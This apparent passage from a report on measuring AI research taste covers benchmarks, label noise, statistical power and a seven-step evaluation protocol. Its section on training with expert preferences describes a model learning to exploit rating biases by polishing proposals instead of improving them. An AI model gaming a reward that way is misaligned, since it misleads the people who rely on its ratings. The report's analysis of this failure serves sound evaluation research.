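| Reviewers' scores or journals' decisions | The model can predict what a field's gatekeepers approve |
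| Citations | The model can predict what other researchers will cite |
| Results of experiments | The model can predict or find what works |

(There are other answer keys. Zhong and colleagues, for example, score models' proposals by how well they match later publications.)

So far, general-purpose models have scored poorly on benchmarks whose correct answers came from experts, reviewers or journals, but the best of them have scored well when the answers came from experiments.

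### Expert labels

In *TASTE*, published in August 2026, Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. Fable 5 matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs, Kimi K3 on 59% and Grok 4.5 on 58%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest, at 41%. Held-out researchers scored 77%.

The models' scores look very much like the results of guessing. If 19 models guessed at random on each of 92 pairs, their scores would have a standard deviation of 5.2 points, and we would expect the best to score about 60%. The real scores average 52% and have a standard deviation of 5.1 points, so the ranking is almost no evidence of which model has better judgment.

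The newer models did no better than the older ones. Opus 5, the newest of the 19, came out in July 2026 and scored 51%, while Haiku 4.5, the oldest, came out in October 2025 and scored 56%. A model with no judgment would get about half the pairs right by guessing, so a score a few points below 50% is also compatible with guessing, but a much lower score would need another explanation.

Fable 5 seems to have done worse than chance on pairs in which both proposals answered the same research question. It was right on 60% of pairs overall and on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, so it must have been right on only about 4 of the other 18. Someone guessing would do that badly less than 2% of the time.

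This is probably because the model used a different criterion. Researchers and models were both instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. But Baig and colleagues found that the question drove models' predictions in 42% of cases when both proposals shared a question, compared with 5% when they didn't. Hiding the question raised models' accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. So part of the low score comes from failing to follow an instruction rather than from being unable to recognise a good proposal.

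A model might also score badly because it has different values, such as caring more about novelty than these researchers do, but this is less likely because the main test told models to predict the researchers' scores, not to give their own opinion. A model with unusual taste could still do well if it understood what other people like. When Baig and colleagues asked for the models' own opinions instead, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, Sonnet 5 fell from 52% to 46%, and Fable 5 stayed at 60%. With only 92 pairs, changes of this size are weak evidence that the instructions made a difference.

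Models may also have had too little information about the researchers whose taste they were predicting. When Baig and colleagues gave them other proposals along with the researchers' scores and comments, Kimi K3 improved from 59% to 66%, but Opus 5 dropped from 51% to 41%.

Another objection is that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time to judge the proposals. Each researcher spent roughly ten minutes on a proposal, including the discussion, and the models saw only the proposals and the instructions. An experienced researcher deciding whether to spend four months on a project would read related papers and perhaps run a quick experiment first. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. It was the only model that improved both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time, so a lack of thinking time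 probably doesn't explain the other models' scores, though a lack of access to the literature still could.

The comparison with people was also uneven, because the researchers whose scores produced the 77% had discussed the proposals with a partner before giving their final scores, while the models worked alone. A fairer summary is that the models did worse than researchers who had talked the proposals over.

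### How noisy labels limit the score

Even a perfect judge can't score 100% if some of the labels are wrong. Suppose each label is right with probability L, and a model finds the right answer with probability p. If their mistakes are independent, then

score = p × L + (1 − p) × (1 − L)

A perfect judge has a p of 1 and so scores L. On *TASTE*, labels and held-out researchers agreed on 77% of pairs, which would imply an L of about 0.87 if both were equally accurate. On these assumptions, a perfect judge would score about 87%, so a model could score higher than 77%. Fable 5's score of 60% would mean that it was right on about 64% of pairs. A model that scored well above 87% would have to be predicting the researchers' mistakes as well as their correct judgments.

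The limit can be much lower if researchers make the same mistakes. The previous section described 40 imaginary pairs of proposals in which each rater picks the more polished one 90% of the time, although it works better in only 60% of pairs. If a benchmark used one rater's choices as its answer key, a judge that always picked the proposal that works better would score 58%, and a program that always picked the more polished one would score 90%.

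A low score on expert labels doesn't by itself show whether a model has bad judgment or better judgment than the experts. Bad judgment seems more likely for today's models, given how much their answers depend on irrelevant details. For example, swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

### Reviewers' scores

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recognise a badly designed study before anyone runs it. They started with 35,209 submissions to the ICLR conference. They kept papers whose reviewers broadly agreed about soundness, meaning whether the methods could support the conclusions, and dropped those with middling scores. A language model then turned each remaining paper into a proposal by removing the results. This left 641 proposals from papers that reviewers had considered sound and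 458 from papers they had considered unsound.

Twelve models judged each proposal, first with an ordinary prompt and then with a strict prompt to reject anything not clearly strong.

| Average of 12 models | Ordinary prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proposals approved | 91.8% | 36.2% |
| Unsound proposals approved | 74.0% | 19.9% |

The strict prompt made models reject more proposals, both sound and unsound, without making them better at telling the two apart. Models scored 59% with the ordinary prompt and 58% with the strict one, where the score is the average of the share of sound proposals approved and the share of unsound proposals rejected, and guessing gives 50%. GPT-5.4 scored 70% with the ordinary prompt, but with the strict prompt it rejected all 1,099 proposals.

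A filter like this would save a laboratory little effort. If 20 of every 100 proposals were sound, the average model with the ordinary prompt would approve about 18 of them, along with 59 of the unsound ones. Only 24% of the approved proposals would be sound, compared with 20% if the laboratory approved everything.

Models can recognize severe flaws in methods, though GPT-5.4 has difficulty with subtler ones. When Ho and colleagues introduced severe mismatches between the hypothesis and the experiments into 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%.

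The labels have a weakness, because ICLR reviewers had seen the finished paper and may have called a method sound partly because the results were good. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals without the results, one researcher per proposal. The percentages they report imply the following counts.

| | Researcher says sound | Researcher says unsound |
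|---|---|---|
| Reviewers considered it sound | 69 | 50 |
| Reviewers considered it unsound | 17 | 191 |

The researchers and the reviewers agreed on 260 of the 327 proposals (80%, kappa 0.53). This agreement is high for peer review, but Ho and colleagues had already removed papers with middling scores and papers whose reviewers disagreed.

Judged against the reviewers' labels, the researchers caught 92% of the unsound proposals but approved only 58% of the sound ones, for an average of 75%. On the same proposals, the average model scored 59% with the ordinary prompt, and the best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 69%. Unlike the models, which erred towards approval, the researchers erred towards rejection, turning down 50 of the 119 proposals that had led to papers whose methods the reviewers judged sound. Some of those papers probably had strengths that were not yet visible in the plan, which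 limits how well anyone could do on this test.

Replacing the answer key with the researchers' own judgments hardly changed the main result. Models still approved 65% of the proposals that the researchers considered unsound.

### Journals' decisions

A model can score much higher on this kind of benchmark if developers train it on the same kind of answers. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, reduced published articles in eight fields to short pitches that described the research question and theory but left out the methods, results, authors and journal. The task was to identify which of four tiers the article's journal belonged to.

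People also tried this on 120 pitches in management research. Each pitch got about three ratings from a group of 48 experts, who were journal editors and editorial board members, and about 21 from a group of 174 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers.

| Management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Average of 11 leading general-purpose models | 31.1% |
| Experts' majority vote, leaving out ties | 41.6% |
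| Best model trained on journal decisions | 59.2% |

The best model was Qwen3-4B, which is very small by current standards. Gong and colleagues had trained it on 4,479 other pitches and their tiers. The people who rated the pitches agreed with each other only slightly more than they would have by chance, with a kappa between 0.03 and 0.05.

Gong and colleagues argue that single reviewers are noisy, but that thousands of editorial decisions together contain a consistent standard that a model can learn. The results show that the decisions follow a pattern visible in the research question and theory alone, but not that the pattern reflects quality.

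The psychology result gives a reason for doubt. The best trained model identified the correct tier 85.5% of the time from a pitch that contained only the question and theory. Journals also judge methods, results and writing, so if tiers depended mainly on an article's quality, the model should not have been this accurate without seeing them. More likely, journals in different tiers publish different topics and kinds of theory, and the model learned to recognise these.

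Gong and colleagues argue that the models did not rely on simple surface cues, partly because three different models all learned the task in every field. But all three could have learned to rely on the same topics. A stronger test would compare articles that a single journal accepted with articles it rejected, because their topics would be more alike. Every article in this benchmark had been published somewhere.

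The comparison with experts also favours the trained model, because it had seen thousands of example pitches with their answers, while the experts had only their own idea of what a top journal wants. An editor who rates a pitch highly because its idea is excellent is marked wrong if the article appeared in a minor journal.

### Citations

Benchmarks can also use later citations as the answer key. Baig and colleagues mention projects that measure research taste by how many citations a paper gets or how quickly it gets them. One of these, *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* by Tong and colleagues, also uses citations for training. Gong and colleagues say it rewards a model according to the citation counts of accepted papers.

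A citation benchmark is cheap because it doesn't require recruiting experts, and it can include thousands of papers. It also reflects the reactions of many researchers instead of two or three reviewers. But a high score would show only that a model can predict attention. The model could get much of its score by predicting which topics were about to become popular, and it would then steer anyone who used it to choose projects towards those topics. As Gong and colleagues point out, reviewers also can't see citations when they decide whether an idea is worth pursuing.

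Knowing what will be popular is part of research taste, since popular methods are often useful, but it wouldn't help a laboratory find a good question that nobody else is working on.

### Measured results

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) uses no raters. Each of its eight tasks gives a model an open problem in AI research. The model designs an experiment, a separate AI agent writes and runs the code, and the model uses the results to decide what to try next. Every model works with the same coding agent, so a model can't score higher by being a better programmer. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, an AI chip, or after 120 hours in total.

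Sherburn measures taste by how much computing a model saves. A model that reaches an expert's score with half the expert's computing has a multiplier of 2. Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models tested, at 2.3, so it needed about 43% as much computing as the expert. The 95% confidence interval is wide (1.15 to 4.37) because there were only eight tasks. For each task, the expert was the best of at least two people who tried it, so Opus 5.5 beat a higher standard than the typical expert. Its runs also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'.

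The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the models' final scores have doubled only about every 15 months. The multiplier can grow much faster than the scores when extra computing adds little to an expert's score, because the expert then needs much more computing to match a small improvement. For example, if each doubling of computing adds one point to the expert's score, a model that scores one point higher than the expert at every level of computing has a multiplier of 2, and a model that scores three points higher has a multiplier of 8.

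A high score on *TasteVal* is better evidence of useful judgment than a high score on *TASTE*, because on *TasteVal* an experiment that works counts as a success even if no expert would have chosen it. This fits the earlier study by Wen and colleagues, in which a trained model did at least as well as groups of experts at predicting which of two published methods had performed better.

*TasteVal* covers only part of research taste. Sherburn defines taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, but in these tasks the problem is already chosen. Picking the problem may be the harder part for AI. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models' work with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions.

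Claude models' good results on *TasteVal* are therefore consistent with their poor results on *TASTE*. In *TasteVal*, a model gets repeated feedback on a fixed problem and can recover from a bad first idea. In *TASTE*, it has to guess, without feedback, which of two proposals a particular group of people would rather see someone pursue. The choices that depend most on taste are also the hardest to score with an experiment, because nobody can measure within 40 hours of computing whether a research question was worth asking.

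### When models agree with one another

Language models can agree with one another far more than people do. In Gong and colleagues' study, pairs of models trained on management journals had kappas between 0.50 and 0.60, roughly ten times the level among human raters. This agreement doesn't by itself show that the models have found something that people miss.

But those models were right on only 55–59% of pitches. If their mistakes had been independent and spread evenly over the other three tiers, two models would have agreed on about 39% of pitches, for a kappa of about 0.18. They agreed much more often because they had learned from the same records and the same pitches were easy or hard for them. Asking a second model is therefore a much weaker check than asking a second independent expert.

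Ho and colleagues report a more extreme case. With the ordinary prompt, LLaMA-3.3-70B approved 98.0% of the unsound proposals and GPT-4o approved 94.5%. If the reviewers' labels are right, the two models agreed on the wrong verdict for at least 92.5% of the unsound proposals. A panel of such models would look very reliable because its members agree, and adding more of them would not correct their shared errors.

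### Training models on expert preferences

Developers can use expert ratings to train models as well as to test them. They first train a reward model to predict how highly people would rate an answer, then train another model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Bao and colleagues built a reward model from scientists' ratings of AI hypotheses, and it picked the hypothesis that scientists preferred in 62–69% of pairs.

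That is enough to help sort a long list of hypotheses, since even a weak preference adds up over many choices. But the second model may learn to do whatever raises the predicted rating, including things unrelated to quality. If a bias adds half a point to the average rating in a survey, exploiting it can become the easiest way to get a better score in training.

Even just selecting ideas by predicted rating favors polish as well as quality. Suppose a predicted rating is the sum of an idea's quality and its polish, which are unrelated and vary by the same amount. If a developer generates 1,000 ideas and keeps the one with the highest predicted rating, that idea will on average be about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean in both quality and polish, so half of its advantage in predicted rating comes from polish. Choosing by quality alone would have produced an idea about 3.2 standard deviations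 above the mean in quality.

Training could be worse than selection, because a model can probably learn to polish its proposals much more easily than to have better ideas. Most of the improvement in ratings might then come from polish. Collecting more ratings from the same kind of expert would make the reward model predict approval more accurately, and so make it better at rewarding polish.

Training a model on scientists' preferences about hypotheses would probably push it towards familiar ideas. The scientists in Bao and colleagues' survey were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own. A reward model isn't given the scientist's own hypothesis, but it can often predict that hypothesis from the research puzzle, because the scientist's hypothesis is often the obvious answer. A model trained on these preferences could learn to propose what researchers in the field were already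 going to try.

There is little direct evidence of how far this happens with research ideas. No one seems to have trained a system to write ideas that experts like, then carried out its ideas from before and after training to compare them. The closest evidence comes from models that judge ideas. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the researchers' scores, the models' explanations often relied on simple shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. These shortcuts may have raised some models' scores on *TASTE*, but they would not help a model judge a proposal that used a new technique.

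## How many raters and ideas does a trustworthy comparison need?

Ranking individual ideas requires many raters per idea, often a dozen or more. Testing whether AI ideas are better than human ideas on average requires many ideas, but a few raters for each are enough.

### Ranking individual ideas

If one rater's reliability is about 0.25, as in grant review, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the panel reliabilities below. The last column shows how often a panel would rank the better of two randomly chosen ideas first, if scores follow a bell curve. "Better" means only that a very large panel would prefer it.

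| Raters per idea | Reliability of their average | Better idea ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 12 | 0.80 | 85% |
| 27 | 0.90 | 90% |

Using twelve raters per idea instead of three quadruples the cost and corrects about ten in every hundred comparisons. At the 2024 study's rates of $25 and 32 minutes per review, twelve reviews for each of 100 ideas would cost $30,000 and take 640 hours.

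Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, estimated that NIH applications need many more reviewers. They used an experiment in which 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 applications, so each application had about 26 reviews, whereas a real one gets about three. For overall impact, the score that matters most for funding, they estimated a reliability of 0.2 with three reviewers and 0.5 with 12. These estimates imply that one reviewer has a reliability of about 0.08 and that reaching 0.80 would take 48 reviewers.

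One reason for the gap is that the NIH eventually funded all 48 applications, although half of them were earlier versions that it had turned down. This is the range restriction that Erosheva and colleagues warn about. So the estimate of 48 reviewers is too high for sorting ideas of mixed quality, but may be about right for choosing among ideas that are all fairly good.

Reviewers agreed most about the investigator, but even there the ratings of three reviewers had a reliability of only about 0.3. Rating the significance of the research with a reliability of 0.5 would take 17 reviewers if differences in leniency don't matter, and 21 if they do. Forscher and colleagues suspect that reviewers judged investigators by counting grants and publications, and note that such shortcuts are reliable but not necessarily valid. The Dutch experiment found the same pattern. Raters of anonymous AI proposals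 can't use these shortcuts because they have no investigator to judge.

### Comparing two sources on average

When a study compares averages, much of the noise in single ratings cancels out. The uncertainty that remains is

variance of the gap = (2 / ideas per source) × (variance between ideas + variance within an idea / raters per idea)

Adding ideas shrinks every term, while adding raters shrinks only the last. The table shows three ways to allocate 300 reviews per source, assuming single reviews have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The last column gives the true gap, equal to 2.8 standard errors, that would produce a statistically significant result 80% of the time.

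| Design, for each source | Reliability of one idea's average | Gap it would usually detect |
|---|---|---|
| 300 ideas, 1 rater each | 0.25 | 0.34 points |
| 100 ideas, 3 raters each | 0.50 | 0.42 points |
| 25 ideas, 12 raters each | 0.80 | 0.66 points |

The best design for ranking ideas is the worst for comparing the sources they come from. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found the same pattern in real ratings. Studies that rated each document once consistently produced more stable results than studies that rated half as many documents twice.

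*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) seems to contradict this. In its simulations, collecting as many as 100 responses per item could give more reproducible results than spreading the same budget over more items. But it compares two AI models on the same items, so differences between items partly cancel, which probably makes it more important to measure responses to each item precisely. Those differences don't cancel in a comparison of AI and human ideas, because each group contains different ideas.

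There are two reasons to use more than one rater anyway. With a single rating per idea, nobody can measure how much raters agree. Ideas can also cost far more than reviews. In the execution study, Si and colleagues paid researchers $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,660 per idea, and paid reviewers $50 per review. For a fixed budget, the best number of raters is

raters per idea = √(cost of an idea / cost of a review × variance within an idea / variance between ideas)

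If one review of a finished paper has a reliability of 0.3, this gives about 11 reviews per project. The study had about four, which was too few, but 11 would have reduced the standard error by only about 7% for the same money.

### Why reviews of the same idea are not independent

In the execution study, human ideas scored higher overall than AI ideas (4.00 to 3.41). The difference was significant when Si and colleagues treated each of the 181 reviews as a separate data point (p = 0.01), but not when they averaged the reviews for each of the 43 ideas (p = 0.175).

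Reviews of the same project are all affected by whatever is particular to that project. If a researcher makes a programming mistake that ruins the results of one AI idea, four reviewers will give it low scores, but those scores all reflect the same mistake and shouldn't count as four independent pieces of evidence about AI ideas. If a thousand people reviewed one AI project and one human project, we would know very precisely which project experts prefer, but almost nothing about AI ideas in general.

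A standard formula shows how much information the reviews really contain:

effective reviews = reviews / (1 + (reviews per idea − 1) × reliability of one review)

With 4.2 reviews per idea and a reliability of 0.3, the 181 reviews give about as much information as 92 independent ones. The standard error rises from 0.23 points to 0.32, so the human lead shrinks from 2.6 standard errors to about 1.8.

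Changing the unit from reviews to ideas explains only part of the p-value's rise from 0.01 to 0.175. The test on reviews was one-sided (it tested only whether AI ideas scored lower), which halves the p-value, while the test on ideas was two-sided. Both p-values also include a correction for testing several measures. If both tests are two-sided and uncorrected, the p-value is about 0.01 for reviews and between 0.04 and 0.09 for ideas (assuming the correction covered the four measures reported together). So there is weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

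Averaging the reviews of each idea is a simple fix, but it ignores the raters. Each of the 58 reviewers assessed two to five projects, so one harsh reviewer could lower several scores. A model with random effects handles both problems at once:

score = overall average + effect of the source + effect of the idea + effect of the rater + remainder

"Random" means that the model treats these ideas and raters as samples from larger populations. It estimates how much ideas vary and how much raters vary, and its uncertainty about the effect of the source includes the chance that a study happened to get good human ideas or raters who were harsh on AI ones. To separate these effects, each rater has to score several ideas and each idea needs several raters. Forscher and colleagues used a similar model without the source term and found that most of the variation in scores was not due to differences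 between proposals or between reviewers.

Accounting for differences between individual raters usually makes a study more expensive. In simulations with one dataset, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 when the analysis tracked each rater's behavior across items.

In the execution study, about two thirds of the variance in the estimated gap comes from having only 43 ideas, so even unlimited reviews would reduce the standard error only from 0.32 points to about 0.26. Detecting a lead of this size 80% of the time would take about 54 finished projects from each source, which would cost roughly $300,000 at the same rates, excluding computing.

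The study's main finding, that AI ideas' scores fell further than human ideas' scores, is significant even with ideas as the units, because the difference is large, at 1.35 points on the overall score. Si and colleagues say that analyzing changes in score removes the variation in quality between ideas. Here it added noise instead, because an idea's scores before and after were almost uncorrelated. The standard error of the change in overall score was about 0.43 points, larger than for the later scores alone.

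### What 92 pairs can show

Fable 5's score of 60% on the 92 pairs in *TASTE* has a standard error of

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 92) = 0.051

or about 5 points, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. This assumes 92 independent pairs, but the pairs come from only 50 proposals. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, and a model that misjudges one of them can lose up to 11 points. If a model's results on two pairs that share a proposal have a correlation of just 0.1, the standard error is at least 6.7 points.

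Baig and colleagues also report scores on the 52 pairs without those four proposals, and the ranking changes a good deal.

| | All 92 pairs | 52 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out researchers | 77% | 70% |
| Fable 5 | 60% | 62% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 52% |
| Grok 4.5 | 58% | 45% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 56% | 40% |

Haiku 4.5 must have been right on about 77% of the pairs with the four common proposals and only 40% of the rest. Fable 5's gap to the researchers also shrinks from 17 points to 8, which is less than one standard error on so few pairs. The evidence that the best model judges proposals worse than researchers do is therefore weaker than it appears from the headline figures.

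Differences between models are even harder to detect. If two models' mistakes are unrelated, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 7 points. A measured difference must then be about 14 points to be significant, and the true difference must be about 21 points for the benchmark to detect it 80% of the time. Models that tend to make the same mistakes are easier to compare, because only the pairs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. If there are 28 such pairs, a difference of 11 or 12 points is significant.

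The largest difference on *TASTE* is 19 points, between the highest and lowest of 19 models, Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If all 19 had guessed at random, the expected difference between the highest and lowest would also be 19 points. The same difference would look significant if someone had decided in advance to compare those two models.

Samples of this size are common. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) surveyed studies from a 2019 language-processing conference. Of the experiments in which people rated systems' output on a scale, 69% used 100 items or fewer. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which presents a method for deciding whether a language model can replace human annotators, recommends at least 100 items. It also found that results need more items to stabilize when people agree less, as they usually do about research ideas.

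*TasteVal* has a sample size of eight tasks, no matter how many experiments a model runs on each. With 32 similar tasks, Sherburn could expect the 95% interval for the best model's multiplier to narrow from 1.15–4.37 to roughly 1.6–3.2.

### Several measures and several tests

A study that tests five independent measures at the usual 5% level has up to a 23% chance of at least one false positive. Comparing every pair among 19 models takes 171 tests, and on average eight or nine would be significant even if all the models were equally good.

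Si and colleagues corrected for this by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of significant results that are false. The usual method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies each by the number of tests, and divides it by its rank. For example, if the second smallest of four p-values is 0.0875, it becomes 0.0875 × 4 / 2, or 0.175.

Such corrections can change a study's conclusion. Yu and colleagues tested ten versions of their idea generator on 40 topics, with language models as judges. They averaged the scores within each topic and treated each topic as one data point, which is sensible because ideas on the same topic draw on the same papers. Their full system scored higher on novelty of method than a version that proposed ideas in one step, but no difference in this measure was statistically significant after the correction.

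No formula can correct for tests that a study doesn't report. Researchers who collect ratings of novelty, excitement, feasibility and overall quality can build the paper around whichever favours their system. They can also choose between reviews and ideas as units, or between one-sided and two-sided tests, after seeing which gives the better result. Registering the main measure and the analysis in advance prevents this, because readers can check which test was planned as the main one. The other measures are still useful as leads for later studies.

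In the execution study, Si and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that human and AI ideas would score differently after being carried out. They reported that they lacked the statistical power to confirm it, although one of their analyses gave p = 0.01.

### Numbers to plan with

These figures assume a single-rater reliability of 0.25 (except where stated), a standard deviation of 1.5 points for single reviews, and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. They also assume that differences in leniency cancel out and pairs are independent.

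| Aim | Number needed |
|---|---|
| Rank ideas with a reliability of 0.50 | 3 raters per idea |
| Rank ideas with a reliability of 0.80 | 12 raters per idea |
| The same, if one rater's reliability is 0.08 | about 48 raters per idea |
| Detect an average gap of 0.5 points | 71 ideas per source with 3 raters each, or 141 with 1 |
| Detect an average gap of 0.25 points | about 280 ideas per source with 3 raters each |
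| Distinguish a model with 60% accuracy from guessing | about 195 pairs |
| Distinguish two models 10 points apart, if their mistakes are unrelated | about 390 pairs |
| Distinguish two models 5 points apart, if their mistakes are unrelated | about 1,570 pairs |

No sample size removes a bias that the raters share.

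## How should an evaluation of AI research taste be designed?

In an evaluation of research taste, raters should predict specific results, and evaluators should then carry out a random sample of the ideas, including ones the raters disliked, to check the predictions. The protocol below has seven steps, each meant to prevent a particular failure. No study seems to have followed all seven.

### Step 1: State the claim and the outcome

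Before collecting any ideas, organisers should write down which claim they are testing: that experts like a system's ideas, that the ideas succeed, or that the system improves science. Otherwise they can set out to measure success and end up reporting whichever result looks best.

Each idea also needs its own outcome. Wang and colleagues required every proposal in their benchmark to name a minimal test, the measure that would decide it, and the results that would support or refute the hypothesis. For the monitoring proposal from the first section, the hypothesis might be supported if an AI model's attacks succeed at least ten percentage points more often after the model has observed the monitoring software, and refuted if the rise is less than two points. Someone other than the author should approve these thresholds, because authors have an incentive to set easy tests.

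### Step 2: Give people and AI systems the same chances

Extra attempts can make a system look much better without improving its judgment. Zhang and colleagues give an example from MLE-bench, a set of 75 data-science competitions. OpenAI's o1-preview reached medal standard in 16.9% of single attempts, but with eight attempts per competition it did so at least once 34.1% of the time.

One simple design has each researcher and each run of the AI system read the same papers, draft ten ideas and choose one to submit. Nobody else should choose among the drafts, or the study will partly test that person's taste. A laboratory that only wants to decide whether to pay for researchers or the AI system could instead give each the same budget.

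If organisers also add one of each writer's rejected drafts to the pool, they can test research taste directly by checking whether the chosen ideas do better than the rejected ones.

### Step 3: Hide the source and check that it stayed hidden

Both sides should write to the same template and word limit. Editing the ideas afterwards works less well because the editor has to decide what counts as content.

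After each rating, the rater should guess whether a person or an AI system wrote the idea. If raters guess correctly much more than half the time, as they did in Zhong and colleagues' study, their ratings may partly reflect their attitudes to AI.

Organisers can also test whether style affects ratings by rewording some proposals without changing their content. Wang and colleagues had their AI judge compare an original proposal with a harmless rewrite 120 times, and it rated every pair a tie. Expert raters could take the same test. If raters compare ideas in pairs, organisers should randomise which idea comes first. When Wang and colleagues swapped the order in 1,200 pairs, the same AI judge produced no consistent winner in 250 of them.

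### Step 4: Mix in ideas whose results are known

Some of the ideas should come from finished projects, so that organisers can measure the raters' accuracy straight away. Public results are a plentiful source. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards and sorted them by how far apart the two methods' results were. But raters may have read published results, and AI systems may have trained on them. Unpublished projects are safer, including ones that a laboratory abandoned. (The 43 finished projects in the execution study would have been ideal until Si and colleagues published the results.)

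Someone has to carefully describe each project as it looked before the work began, without hinting at the outcome. When Mule and colleagues checked descriptions that a language model had written, about 8% contained errors and another 4% left out important details.

Control ideas measure a panel's accuracy much more precisely than one rater's. A rater who gets 13 of 20 control pairs right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 43% to 82%. Twenty pairs are therefore enough to catch a careless rater, but not to rank the raters.

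### Step 5: Ask for probabilities as well as preferences

Raters should say which idea they prefer, and separately give the probability of each result named in step 1. This stops them from assuming that an exciting method will work. It also produces answers that organisers can score later, usually with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

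The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the idea succeeds and 0 if it fails. Lower scores are better. Someone who predicts a 70% chance of success scores 0.09 if the idea succeeds and 0.49 if it fails. Always predicting 50% scores 0.25.

Raters who exaggerate their confidence can expect a worse Brier score, for which lower is better. A rater who believes that an idea has a 70% chance of success can expect an average score of 0.21 by reporting 70%, but 0.25 by reporting 90%.

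An AI system can forecast the same results from the same proposals. Its Brier score then measures its taste without relying on experts to approve its choices.

### Step 6: Keep every rating

Organisers should publish each rater's scores and forecasts, with a code in place of the rater's name, and report how far raters disagreed. An average doesn't show disagreement, since scores of 1, 5 and 9 have the same average as three scores of 5. Two groups could recalculate the reliability of the 2024 novelty ratings only because they had the individual scores. If raters discuss the ideas, organisers should also keep the private ratings from before the discussion.

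### Step 7: Carry out a random sample

Organisers have to test some ideas that the panel rated poorly as well as its favourites. Otherwise they have nothing to compare the favourites with, which was the problem with the Co-Scientist experiments.

The best way to choose which ideas to test is to group them by forecast and draw at random from each group, so that the sample covers the whole range of forecasts. Organisers can test more of the favourites, as long as every other idea still has a known chance of selection. An idea with a one in ten chance then counts ten times in the analysis.

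Whoever carries out the ideas should not know their source or ratings, should have the same budget for each, and should test each idea as given. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes AI agents that may repair their own code but may not change the hypothesis, because the score would then no longer be evidence about the idea they received. The evaluation should also include a few ideas that have already worked elsewhere. If those fail too, the execution is probably at fault.

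### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether an AI system has better ideas than researchers for getting a small language model to answer "I don't know" to questions it can't answer correctly. An idea succeeds if it closes at least 10% of the gap between the model's current score and a perfect score, on a test that neither the AI system nor the researchers have seen, without harming the model's other abilities. The numbers here are invented.

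- Forty researchers each draft ten ideas and submit three, and 40 separate runs of the AI system do the same. This gives 120 ideas from each source, and the researchers receive $300 per idea.
- Sixty other researchers each review 12 new ideas, six from each source, and eight control ideas with known results. Every new idea gets three reviews, at $25 each.
- The laboratory splits each source's ideas into a half with higher forecasts and a half with lower ones, then draws 40 at random from each half. An AI agent carries them out and a person checks the code, for $400 per idea.
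- The agent also tries ten ideas that have already worked elsewhere.

The study costs $134,000. Before the results come in, the raters find the AI ideas more exciting and give them an average 45% chance of success, compared with 38% for the human ideas.

| Group | Average forecast | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, higher forecasts | 50% | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Human ideas, lower forecasts | 26% | 12 of 40 (30%) |
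| AI ideas, higher forecasts | 57% | 14 of 40 (35%) |
| AI ideas, lower forecasts | 33% | 6 of 40 (15%) |

The experts' forecasts had some predictive value, as ideas with higher forecasts succeeded 20 percentage points more often (95% interval from about 6 to 34 points). But the experts misjudged how the AI and human ideas would compare. The AI ideas succeeded 15 points less often than the human ones (interval from about 1 to 29 points), and the forecasts for them were 20 points too high on average. The evidence for the 15-point gap is fairly weak, because three ideas from one writer are not fully independent, so the true interval is probably wider.

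The bias cancels out the experts' foresight. If each forecast equalled its group's average, their Brier score would be 0.224, slightly worse than the 0.219 they would get by forecasting the overall success rate of 32.5% for every idea. Lowering every forecast for an AI idea by 20 percentage points would improve their score to 0.204. A laboratory could therefore use these experts to choose among AI ideas, but not to choose between AI and human ones.

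If the laboratory had tested only the ideas with higher forecasts, it would have seen 34 of 80 succeed, but would not have known that only 18 of the other 80 did.

Other results would have led to other conclusions.

| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Both halves succeed equally often | Experts have little or no foresight here, since a difference of more than about 15 points is unlikely |
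| AI ideas succeed more often, although experts expected less of them | The system is better than expert preference suggests |
| AI ideas succeed more often, as experts expected | Expert preference was right about the sources, for this kind of problem |
| Experts do well on control ideas but badly on new ones | The control ideas were too easy, or their descriptions gave away the results |
| The AI system's own forecasts score better than the experts' | The system is the better judge of these ideas, whoever has the better ideas |
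| The agent fails with ideas that worked elsewhere | The study says little about any of the ideas |

### Lotteries in research funding

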